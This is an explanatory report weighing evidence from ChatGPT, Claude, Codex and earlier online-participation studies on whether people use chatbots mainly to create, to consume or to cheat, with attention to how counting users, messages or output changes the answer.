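# Do people use general-purpose AI to create, or mainly to consume and cheat? The evidence on chatbot use and on what wide access changes

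## What counts as creating, consuming and cheating, and how each can be measured

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people now use chatbots, the best known of which are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a tenth of the world's adults had taken it up by July 2025. The same program can draft a wedding speech, explain a tax form, keep a lonely person company or do a pupil's homework. People disagree about which of these uses become most common when access is wide.

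On the hopeful view, many people have ideas but lack the skill, time or equipment to carry them out, so easy access to skill should let many more of them write, make films, build software and start businesses. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls for access to AI to be treated as a basic right, because people can use it to "unlock their potential and shape their own future". Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, came to something close to this view in October 2025, just after OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. He at first preferred Vibes, a rival feed from Meta that suited people who only wanted to watch, but then Sora's fans told him they were spending hours making videos. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he wondered whether the old rule that 1% of users create and 90% consume is fixed or just a result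 of how hard creating used to be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that "30-something percent" of Sora's active users were creators in its first few days.

Sceptics expect most people to use AI to consume answers and entertainment and to avoid effort. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that all media are turning into television, with Sora and Vibes among his examples; Cal Newport sets out the argument in *Why is the Internet Becoming TV?*. On effort, Compact's *The Coming AI Cataclysm* grants that AI is a boon to people who already have the motivation and background to learn. But it expects AI to ruin universal education, because people learn to use AI well through an education that did not rely on it.

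Both camps pointed to Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app's downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the date it closed. The decline and closure support the sceptics a little. Altman's figure came from the first days of an invitation-only launch, and he did not say how much a person had to make to count as a creator. But he had said that no advertising could cover the cost of people making jokes for three friends, so the app could have failed on cost even if its users loved making things.

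### The terms, and three cases that strain them

Creating means making something the user intends to keep, use or show after the session, such as a letter, a picture or a program. Consuming means taking in an answer, advice, entertainment or company without making a lasting product. Neither term implies a judgment of value, so a dull poem still counts as creating, and getting an answer that sends someone to hospital in time still counts as consuming.

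Cheating means handing in AI work as one's own where the rules of a course or examination forbid it. Both the rule and the submission lie outside the chat. Substitution means using AI in place of effort, a service or a product that the person would otherwise have used, so identifying it requires some idea of what they would have done without AI. The categories overlap, since a forbidden essay is a created text, an act of cheating and a substitute for effort. The shares of chatbot use that count as creating, consuming and cheating therefore need not add up to 100%.

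A student who asks a chatbot to explain why the Weimar Republic fell is consuming, by the definitions above. She may then use what she learned to write her own essay, or paste the explanation into her coursework under her own name, or she may just have been curious. Her request is the same in each case, so whether she has cheated depends only on what she does next and what her teacher allows.

When a worker has a chatbot tidy up a draft report, the report is a lasting product, but the worker wrote most of it. OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. Under the definitions in its *Signals individual data*, the worker's request is "doing" because the worker wants an output, and so is a request to write the entire report from scratch. People mix such requests in real writing sessions. In the second experiment of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026),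 200 people with access to AI sent it 612 requests, about three each, while working on a set writing task. About 60% of the requests concerned drafting, 28% creative advice and 7% editing. Whether a person "created with AI" can therefore depend on which of their requests a researcher examines.

A parent who uses AI to make a picture for a child's birthday has created something. A dozen guests see it and nobody sells it, so no sales figure or download count will include it. It may have replaced a card from a shop, an hour with crayons, or nothing. There may be a lot of this small-scale creation, since Altman told Stratechery that small groups were sharing funny clips on Sora more than he had expected.

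### Why the unit matters

A message is one request typed by a user, and a conversation is a whole exchange, which may include many messages. The same facts can lead to opposite headlines depending on whether we count people, messages or output.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 95 only ask questions over one week. Each asks ten and gets answers of about 200 words. The other five build programs. Each sends 150 messages that week, all about the program, and gets about 1,000 words of code and text in reply to each message.

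| What one counts | 95 people asking | 5 people building | Creating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Messages | 950 | 750 | 44% |
| Words of output | 190,000 | 750,000 | 80% |

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things: the share of users who create, the share of messages that ask for creative work, and the share of the AI's output that goes to such work. A writer can therefore quote 5% to argue that hardly anyone creates with AI, or 80% to argue that creation is booming.

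Small changes to the example change the figures a lot. Suppose the five builders switch from a chatbot, which mainly replies, to an agent, an AI system that uses tools and files to carry out tasks with many steps. Each builder now gets the same programs with ten instructions a week. The share of messages used for creating drops from 44% to 5% (50 of 1,000), although everyone has made as much as before.

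Or suppose that each of the 95 users replaces one question a year with a request for a birthday picture. The share of users who created something that year rises from 5% to 100%, but the share of messages used for creating rises only from 44.1% to 44.2%. Surveys that ask whether someone has "ever" made an image or a text with AI would show the increase in users but not how rarely most of them create.

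OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Because a count of tasks ever tried can't fall, the share of people who have ever created with ChatGPT will tend to rise as accounts age, even if weekly habits stay the same.

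### Who made things online before chatbots

Creators were usually a small minority online long before ChatGPT. The best-known account is *Participation Inequality* (2006) by Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in how people use websites. Nielsen wrote that in most online communities, 90% of users "lurk", meaning they read but never contribute, 9% contribute a little and 1% account for almost all the activity. He credited the first close study of the pattern to Will Hill, a colleague at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. Nielsen's figures are round numbers, and measured cases differ from them.

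Wikipedia is the most famous example. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt analysed every edit from its first ten years, 2001 to 2010, about 250 million edits. Purdue University's *Wikipedia’s 1%* (2017) reports that the top 1% of editors wrote about 80% of the content; Vice gives the figure as 77%. The people in the top 1% changed over the years, but the ratio stayed the same. Most people who use Wikipedia only read it, so these editors are far less than 1% of all users.

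van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, could at least count the registered members who stayed silent. He studied four support forums, for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and giving up smoking, with 63,990 members and 578,349 posts between them. The most active 1% wrote 74% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 25%, and the remaining 90% wrote under 2%. This looks like Nielsen's rule to the letter, but part of the fit comes from the method. Van Mierlo ranked the members and cut the list at 1% and 10%, which made the other 90% "lurkers" whatever they had done. In fact 19% of members had posted at least once, and the lurker group included some 6,000 of them. In two British communities for people with lung conditions, 60% to 70% of registered users had never posted, as *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports,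 which leaves 30% to 40% who had.

*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, surveyed 2,745 American adults who use the app and observed the accounts of the 869 who volunteered their usernames. Some 52% had posted a video, and 40% had posted one that the public could see. But the 25% of users who posted the most produced 98% of the public videos. The median poster had posted six public videos over the life of the account.

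These cases bear on Ben Thompson's question about law and barriers. Half of users have posted where posting takes only a phone and a minute, compared with a fifth on the health forums. Easier tools seem to increase the number of people who make something at least once, but they have done much less to spread output more evenly. The comparison is rough, because a forum for people in distress differs from TikTok in far more than ease of use. But it gives reason to expect that AI will lead more people to try making something, while a small group continues to make most of the output.

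A low share of creators among chatbot users is therefore not unique to AI. A share well above 1% wouldn't prove that AI had made people more creative either, because the older figures count only public contributions and would leave out the birthday picture and the tidied report.

The older studies also give reasons not to treat consumption as idleness. David Churbuck, who quoted *Participation Inequality* at length on his blog, objected that he knew many of his readers followed him closely and saved their remarks for email or conversation. Van Mierlo concluded that lurkers add little or nothing to a forum's value for others, but he also cites earlier work on the panic forum in which lurkers completed more sessions of its therapy programme than posters did, arguably the result that matters for a site meant to treat panic.

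### What each kind of evidence can show

Conversation records show what people ask for, but not what they do with the reply. Surveys show what people remember and are willing to admit. Experiments that randomly give some people access to AI measure its effect on a set task. Market data show what people published and what others bought or used, but not what stayed private. Economic statistics show totals that many things besides AI also affect.

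The records miss some kinds of use more than others. OpenAI's regular data release covers ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage, up to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. If the five builders in the example above moved to Codex, such a record would show 95 people asking questions and no creation. Software also classifies the messages so that researchers don't have to read private conversations, which means every published share depends on an automated estimate of what users wanted.

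Surveys depend on respondents' honesty and memory, which are least reliable when the question is about cheating. Students also broke rules before chatbots existed. Pew's TikTok study avoided relying on self-reports alone by examining respondents' accounts as well as their answers, but it lost the two thirds who did not share a valid username.

Experiments provide the best evidence here on cause and effect, though within narrow limits. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 166 of the 200 people with access to AI (83%) had its help with at least a first draft. Because participants were in the study to write, the figure is good evidence of how people write when they have to and AI is available, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose to write in everyday life.

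Published work has the opposite weakness, because the choices are real but the people who use AI differ from those who do not. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) gives posts an AI score and compares the highest-scoring authors with the lowest-scoring. The high scorers posted more often, wrote longer posts (173 words against 144), and included a request to share in 5.6% of their posts, against 2.2% for the low scorers. AI may have made them more productive, or people who were already seeking an audience may have taken up AI sooner. In the second case, the gap would reflect selection, meaning who chose to use AI rather than what AI did. The study partly addresses this by comparing posts by the same author, which rules out fixed differences between authors. Posts with higher AI scores still drew more reactions and comments, though authors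 may use AI more for the posts that matter most to them.

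## What ChatGPT's own records show people asking for

OpenAI holds the largest record of what people ask a chatbot for, and it has published two sets of statistics from it. Chatterji and colleagues, all but one of whom had posts at OpenAI, covered May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI Signals, the company's regular data release, now covers July 2024 to September 2026. In both, writing and programming make up a shrinking share of messages. That decline doesn't by itself support the sceptics, because the number of these messages can rise while their share falls, and because some of the people who build the most with AI don't appear in these records.

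### How OpenAI labels messages that nobody reads

For the 2025 paper, the researchers randomly sampled conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals sign up for themselves, and picked one message at random from each, for a total of about a million. Software removed names and other personal details. A language model was then given each message, along with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, and told to choose one label from a list. The researchers repeated this with separate lists for whether the message was part of someone's job, what its topic was, and whether it counted as asking, doing or expressing.

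OpenAI's published instructions for labeling messages allow only two answers to the question about work. A request to rewrite a complaint to the personnel department counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples does not. Homework should therefore be labeled "not work", along with personal use, so the labels can't show how much coursework there is, and there could be a lot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used separate labels for work, coursework and personal use. Coursework was about as common as work. Many of the volunteers were students who did small paid jobs online, so the balance would differ among office workers.

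The topic question has 24 possible answers, which OpenAI groups into seven broad topics. These topics are a rough guide to what people want but a poor measure of how much they create. "Technical help" includes both solving an equation for x and writing code, and "multimedia" includes both creating slides for a tax law conference and finding a podcast. Brainstorming names for a coffee shop counts as "practical guidance". A summary of the Book of Matthew counts as "writing", although the person who asked for it may only read it, which would make it consumption.

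Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's labels against those of human readers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share. The human readers often disagreed with each other. On topics, their agreement scored 0.46 on kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. WildChat's users also lean technical, so the test may be a poor guide to how well the model sorts an ordinary person's messages. A share of 1% or 2% for a narrow use is therefore only a rough estimate. Trends are more reliable, because a model that mistakes some editing for tutoring in 2024 will probably do the same in 2026.

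According to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, the sample covers only logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It also excludes Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. For schoolwork, the most important gap is the absence of minors. A 15-year-old who has ChatGPT write her book report is not counted unless she gave a false age. University students who use personal accounts are included, but the data don't distinguish essays they hand in from essays they only read.

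OpenAI is also using its own model to measure how people use its product, while campaigning for access to that product as a basic right. Outsiders can read the labeling instructions and download the totals, but they can't relabel the messages. A company that sells software to businesses would be unlikely to invent a falling share of work use. The more realistic worry is which results OpenAI chooses to headline.

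### Mostly advice, facts and help with text

Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of the messages studied in the 2025 paper: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). The paper's narrower labels better show how often people used ChatGPT in the ways the two camps argue about.

| Use | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
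| Making an image | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Writing fiction, including poems | 1.4% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

Fiction and image making, the uses most people would readily call creative, add up to 5.6%. Programming brings the total to 9.8%, a little less than tutoring alone. Companionship has no separate label. A user who worries that his wife is angry with him goes under relationships, and one who wants ChatGPT to act as his girlfriend goes under role play. Together these labels cover 2.3% of messages. Greetings and small talk add another 2.0%, which keeps the total under 5%, so therapy and romance are not the main use of ChatGPT in these records. There could still be a small group of people who talk to it for hours, since these are shares of messages rather than of users.

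Writing is the largest topic that seems to involve making something. Chatterji and colleagues reported that about two thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it, but somewhat more than half is a fairer estimate. Editing and critique made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, which together come to 54% of writing. The total reaches two thirds only if "argument or summary generation" (3.6%) is added. OpenAI's instructions define that label as covering topics the user has not supplied in detail, and one of the examples is a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is new text of the sort a teacher might worry about.

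In the 2025 paper, OpenAI labeled messages as asking, doing or expressing, regardless of topic. Asking means seeking information or advice. Doing means requesting an output that the model mainly produces, such as an email, a table or code. Expressing covers messages that do neither, such as a remark about one's day. OpenAI counted 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

People mostly wanted ChatGPT to produce something when they were at work, and to tell them something when they weren't. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that doing made up 56% of work messages, and writing alone about 40%. Since doing was 40% of all messages and work was between 27% and 47% of them over the period, doing must have made up roughly 26% to 34% of messages outside work.

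"Doing" comes closer to creation than any of the topics, but it isn't the same. Someone who has ChatGPT pull names and dates out of a document is "Doing" even if she only glances at the list and discards it, while a novelist who talks through a plot with it for an hour and then writes the chapter herself is only "Asking".

### How work use grew while its share fell

The paper's most quoted result is that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. The daily message counts, reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), show that this was not because people gave up on ChatGPT for their jobs.

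| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |
| Work as a share of the total | 47% | 27% | |

People sent 503 million more work messages a day than a year earlier, but non-work messages grew by 1,673 million a day, so work's share of all messages fell by 20 percentage points. About 23% of the added messages were for work.

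If a category's share falls from *s* to *t*, its count still rises if the total grows by a factor of more than *s*/*t*. For work, that threshold was 47/27, or about 1.7, and the total grew by a factor of 5.8, so the count rose. The same rule applies to every falling share in Signals, which publishes shares but not counts.

### What Signals adds, and why its numbers differ

Version 3.0 of Signals came out on October 26, 2026. It uses a million messages a month from adults on individual plans, and the same labelling instructions as the 2025 paper. The journalist Luis Rijo went through all 24 of its spreadsheets for the marketing news site PPC Land. The first four rows and the last row below come from his article *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The fifth row is 100% minus the four topics above it.

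| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| All other topics | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| Work, across all topics | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, but it gained only two points. The "other" row, which combines seeking information, self-expression and messages the model could not classify, gained almost 13.

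These figures don't match those in the 2025 paper, where the non-work share of messages rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) gives the non-work share in the Signals data as 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. The two sources use different methods, so the difference between 73% and 67.8% isn't evidence that work use has begun to recover.

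The biggest known difference is how OpenAI samples messages. The paper took one message from each sampled conversation. Signals samples from all messages, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, so a long conversation has more chances to appear than a short one. Suppose one person sends 50 messages in one conversation to polish a report, while ten others each ask a single question. Writing would on average make up 9% of the sample (1 message in 11) under the paper's method and 83% (50 in 60) under the Signals method. If conversations about work tend to run longer, this would explain why Signals starts with a higher share of work than the paper did.

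The Signals sample has also grown, from 100,000 messages a month in the first version to 300,000 and then, in version 3.0, to a million. Version 3.0 also revised the earlier months, so figures from older releases may not match the new ones. Signals includes the cheap Go plan, which the paper did not. OpenAI adds small random errors to the published figures so that nobody can work out the content of any one message. These errors hardly affect global shares but can matter for small groups.

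OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026), a post that draws on an earlier release, announces a shift in which AI is "no longer just helping people find answers" but helping them get things done. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as they are outside it. This compares two settings, so it can't show a change over time. If anything, it suggests that doing's share of all messages has fallen, because work's share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. If doing stayed at 56% of work messages and 27% of the rest, that fall would lower it from about 42% of all messages to 36%. The 2025 paper did report a decline of this kind, with asking and doing about level in mid-2024 and asking at 52% a year later.

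The post has stronger evidence on images. Images and other media were the fastest-growing topic, reaching 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image model in April, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Some of these messages are requests to read a sign or describe a photograph, but in the 2025 paper about seven in ten were requests to make an image.

### Have people turned to consumption?

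The sceptics can point to a broader decline than the one in writing. The combined share of writing, technical help and all multimedia, a generous definition of making things, fell from 49.6% of messages in July 2024 to 34.8% in September 2026. Growth in images offset less than a third of the decline in writing and technical help.

People appear to use ChatGPT for writing and coding more than they did in mid-2024, even though both now make up a smaller share of messages. By the rule above, the number of writing messages has risen if total messages have grown more than 1.6 times since July 2024 (34.1 divided by 21.4). For technical help the threshold is 2.9. Total messages had already grown 5.8 times in the year to June 2025, and OpenAI has gained several hundred million users since then. Even if growth had stopped at 5.8 times, people would now send about 3.6 times as many writing requests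 as in mid-2024 and about twice as many technical ones. Everyday questions, small talk and picture requests have grown much faster.

Part of this could come from a change in who uses ChatGPT. Among users whose first names OpenAI could classify, those with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from over-65s tripled to 2.7%. Chatterji and colleagues found faster growth in poorer countries, and more work use among educated people in well-paid professions. If early users were more often programmers and office workers, and a wider range of people joined later, the share of coding would fall even if nobody changed their habits.

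But early users changed their habits too. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by when they had signed up and found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within those groups rather than from new users. Rijo also found the same shifts in most of the roughly 150 countries in Signals, so growth in a few large countries can't fully explain them.

The shift away from work doesn't explain most of the decline in writing either. If writing made up 40% of work messages in July 2024, as it did in the 2025 paper, it must have made up about 28% of other messages to give the overall figure of 34.1%. With those two rates held constant, the fall in work's share would have lowered writing only to about 32% of all messages, but it fell to 21.4%. If writing instead made up 50% of work messages at the start, the shift accounts for about half of the decline. Under either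 assumption, writing's share also fell among work messages, personal messages, or both.

People who build things may still have moved to Codex, company accounts or rival products, none of which Signals covers. Such moves would also distort the comparison by sign-up date. If a programmer's employer buys a company account, her work messages disappear from her personal one, and early users seem to have shifted towards leisure when they have only moved their work to another account.

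Some of the accounts that Signals excludes are used heavily. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of client firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, and that businesses are handing over whole tasks to AI. But the report compares firms, so it doesn't show how many people moved from personal accounts to business accounts.

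For coding, the timing helps to separate the explanations. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from about 12% of messages in mid-2024 to about 5% in mid-2025. OpenAI launched the Codex agent only in May 2025, so Codex can have caused little of that drop. Other coding tools were spreading quickly by then, and the researchers suggested that programming had moved to tools outside the chat window. That explanation is plausible for coding, where such tools are popular and clearly better suited to the job. It is weaker for writing, since a person who wants help with a letter to her landlord has much less reason to leave ChatGPT. Technical help also includes maths problems, and coding agents would not explain a decline in those.

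Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study offers a partial check from outside OpenAI. They collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, dated December 2022 to February 2026, from volunteers in four countries and sorted them with OpenAI's labels for asking, doing and expressing. The share of doing did not grow over those three years. Asking declined modestly, and expressing rose from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth or more in all four countries. The same people's habits changed in this way, so new users can't account for all of the shift. The volunteers don't represent their countries, and their ChatGPT histories would miss any coding they had moved to another company's agent. Still, neither this study nor OpenAI's records support the claim that ordinary users are moving from asking to doing.

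## What people take away from a session: records from Claude, Codex and an independent panel

OpenAI's labels describe what a person asks ChatGPT for, while Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has begun to label what the person gets. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, it used software to sort conversations by main output, or "artifact", into more than 30 kinds, including apps, academic papers, recipes and explanations. The conversations came from Claude's chat app and from Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, has separate figures.

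### About half of Claude conversations yield a product

The software found an artifact in 93% of conversations with Claude. That figure could mislead, because Anthropic counts explanations as artifacts, which most people wouldn't. Explanations are the most common kind, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic also gives rough totals for broader groups. The fourth row below is the remainder of the 93%.

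| Main output | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Explanations, guidance and other conversational replies | about a third |
| Documents, presentations and other written deliverables | about a third |
| Apps, scripts and other technical work | about a sixth |
| Other artifacts | about a tenth |
| No artifact | 7% |

About half of conversations yield a product in the stricter sense, a document or program that the user can keep. If everything in the remaining tenth were also a product, the share would be about 60%.

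Even the stricter share, like OpenAI's "doing" label, counts some documents that people discard and leaves out some explanations that they use to build lasting work.

Each conversation also counts once, however long it runs. Anthropic measured the length of work conversations in tokens, the small chunks of text a model processes. Conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. An app therefore took at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, and counting tokens instead of conversations would probably raise the share of products well above half.

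Half is probably too high for chatbots in general, because Claude attracts more programmers than ChatGPT does. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat site, in February 2026, according to the March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026). Technical help of every kind made up less than 5% of ChatGPT messages by September.

### Documents at work, answers at home

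The outputs differ sharply with the purpose of the conversation, which Anthropic's software labels as work, coursework or personal.

| Output | Work | Coursework | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Explanations | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Other leading outputs | Email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% | Educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% | Recommendations 22% |

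Documents are the most common output in work and coursework, at a fifth of conversations. Nearly half of personal conversations end in an explanation or a recommendation. The same divide appears in ChatGPT's records, where people mostly wanted an output at work and information outside it. It is reassuring that two companies with different users and labels both find this.

Documents and academic papers together account for 27% of coursework conversations, though the labels don't show how many of these texts students handed in.

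More than 80% of the conversations that produce creative writing are personal, and these mainly produce fanfiction (stories about characters from existing books, films or games), worldbuilding (inventing the settings for stories) and poetry. Another 13% are for work, mostly scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. So the amateur writers of the hopeful view do exist, and much of what they write would never appear in book sales figures. But creative writing is not among the top three outputs, so it must account for less than 11% of conversations, which limits how many of these writers there can be.

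Writing for an audience, by contrast, is mostly done for work. About 81% of the conversations that produce a blog post or article are for work, as are 80% of those that produce marketing content. If these proportions hold for other chatbots, much of the AI-assisted text that people read online was written for work.

Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People ask less about business letters, marketing copy and slides, and more about their feelings, their health and their investments. Claude Code users still build things at weekends, apparently for themselves. They spend less of their time on data storage and debugging, and more on games, trading programs and designing AI agents.

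Questions about starting a business also peak on Saturday and Sunday, across countries. People may be pursuing their own ambitions when they are off work. But if the peak is in the share of conversations, a drop in office requests would produce some of it even if people asked about new businesses equally often every day. Anthropic's records also don't show whether anyone went on to register a company.

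Personal use rose from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students being on holiday during the February sample. More casual users also signed up around that time.

The holidays can't explain the whole change. Work made up the remaining 46% of conversations in both months. If only coursework had shrunk, personal use would have risen to 38% and work to 50%, so personal use must also have grown relative to work. Programmers contributed to that by moving from the chat site to Claude Code, much as people who built things with ChatGPT may have moved to Codex.

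It is also unclear whether the rise continued. The weekday and weekend figures from the June edition average about 39% over a week if people use Claude equally every day, and less if they use it less at weekends. February's figure was 42%, but the two are only loosely comparable because the June sample includes Cowork, which probably attracts more office work.

Newer users lean towards personal matters. In February, the newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to these, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The tasks most typical of newcomers included checking sports scores and choosing food for a party, but also writing haikus. Revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up were typical of long-standing users. People may learn to bring Claude more ambitious work. It is at least as likely that early adopters were unusual from the start, and that those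 among them who found little use for Claude had left before Anthropic took its sample.

### How much of the making users leave to Claude

Anthropic also uses five patterns to label how a user and Claude divide the work. It groups two of them as automation, in which the user contributes little beyond instructions. In the "directive" pattern, the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document. In the "feedback loop" pattern, the user sends the result back with a brief correction, such as asking for a more casual email.

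The other three patterns count as augmentation. In "task iteration" the user and Claude develop something together over several turns, in "validation" the user has Claude check existing work, and in "learning" the user asks for knowledge.

Automation and augmentation don't correspond to consuming and creating. A shopkeeper who asks for a finished website is automating, and so is a pupil who asks for a finished essay. Someone who asks why volcanoes erupt is augmenting, because learning counts as augmentation. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase came from validation and learning, so it isn't evidence that people were creating more.

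For the June edition, Anthropic's software also rated how much each conversation left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest because they leave little room for choice. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. Users therefore left the most decisions to Claude when making the things that most people would call creations.

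The hopeful camp sees this as the point of the technology, because a person with an idea for a game no longer has to learn programming first. A sceptic can reply that the user of such a tool is more like a customer than an author. The ratings can't settle which description fits, but they show that the answer depends on the tool as well as the task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, which might be one line or include four pages of notes.

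Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their sessions. Some 82% said AI had widened the scope of their work, which suggests that people take on things they would not have done before. A smaller share, 27%, said they had saved money by using AI in place of services they would otherwise have bought. Those who most often handed over whole tasks were about as likely as others to say they were learning more. These are self-assessments from a group in which 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women.

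### Codex: few people, a great deal of output

OpenAI's regular ChatGPT data leave out Codex, so they can't show how many builders have moved there. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses Codex's own records. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and the table shows how far Codex had spread by mid-June among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex.

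| Type of account | Users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company or other organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The first row resembles the earlier invented example of 95 people who ask questions and five who build programs. Fewer than 1% of individual users were on Codex. If the share had been exactly 1%, each would have generated about 20 times as much output there as the average user did on ChatGPT, so the true multiple is higher. Adding Codex to ChatGPT's records would therefore hardly change the share of individuals who create, but it would add a lot to the amount they make.

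Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT messages. Given the first row, individual users moving to Codex could explain that fall only if fewer than 1% of users had been sending more than a tenth of all messages, most of them about writing. Moves to company accounts or to other firms' products could still explain it.

Codex is spreading fastest among people who don't write software. In a post that accompanied the study, OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on organisations' accounts between August 2025 and early June 2026. Growth that large is only possible from a tiny base. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts the total number of weekly users at more than 5 million in June, about a fifth of them "knowledge workers", who mainly make things like reports and spreadsheets.

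Johnston and colleagues describe work with Codex as production, in contrast to the consultation typical of ChatGPT. That is fair on the whole, although one of the leading uses of Codex is to understand existing code, which is closer to asking. Other companies' agents handle more consumer tasks. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Yang and others on a browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search company. Its users gave it shopping, media and travel tasks as well as work. An agent that books a flight does something for its user without creating anything.

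Requests have also become larger. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more without AI. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These estimates come from a model that read the text of requests from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They measure what people asked for, and some of those eight-hour jobs will have failed. The measure also rises when people use Codex more, even if their requests get no bigger. If one request in 500 were that large, a person who sent ten a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one, and a person who sent 150 would have a 26% chance. A fifteenfold increase in requests per user seems unlikely in five months, so people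 probably did hand over bigger jobs, but that shift may be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Most users outside OpenAI still work with one agent at a time. In a week in June, 64% of individual users and 67% of users at organisations never ran two at once, while 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of its models, training in using them and a strong interest in their success. They show what is possible when AI is cheap and the employer is enthusiastic, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary office worker will use Codex.

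### Work outside one's own trade

If AI gives people skills they lack, some of them should start doing tasks that belong to other jobs. To look for this, Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, compared workers' ChatGPT requests with the tasks historically associated with their occupations. They found that 16.8% of work messages concerned another occupation's tasks. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) reported a larger figure from the same study, roughly 44%, which is a share of only the messages specific to some occupation. Together the two figures imply that about 39% of work messages were occupation-specific. The rest concerned tasks common to many jobs.

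Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and concluded that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities. That is a reason for caution about the split, because moving some of those chats into specific occupations could raise or lower the 44%, depending on which occupations those were.

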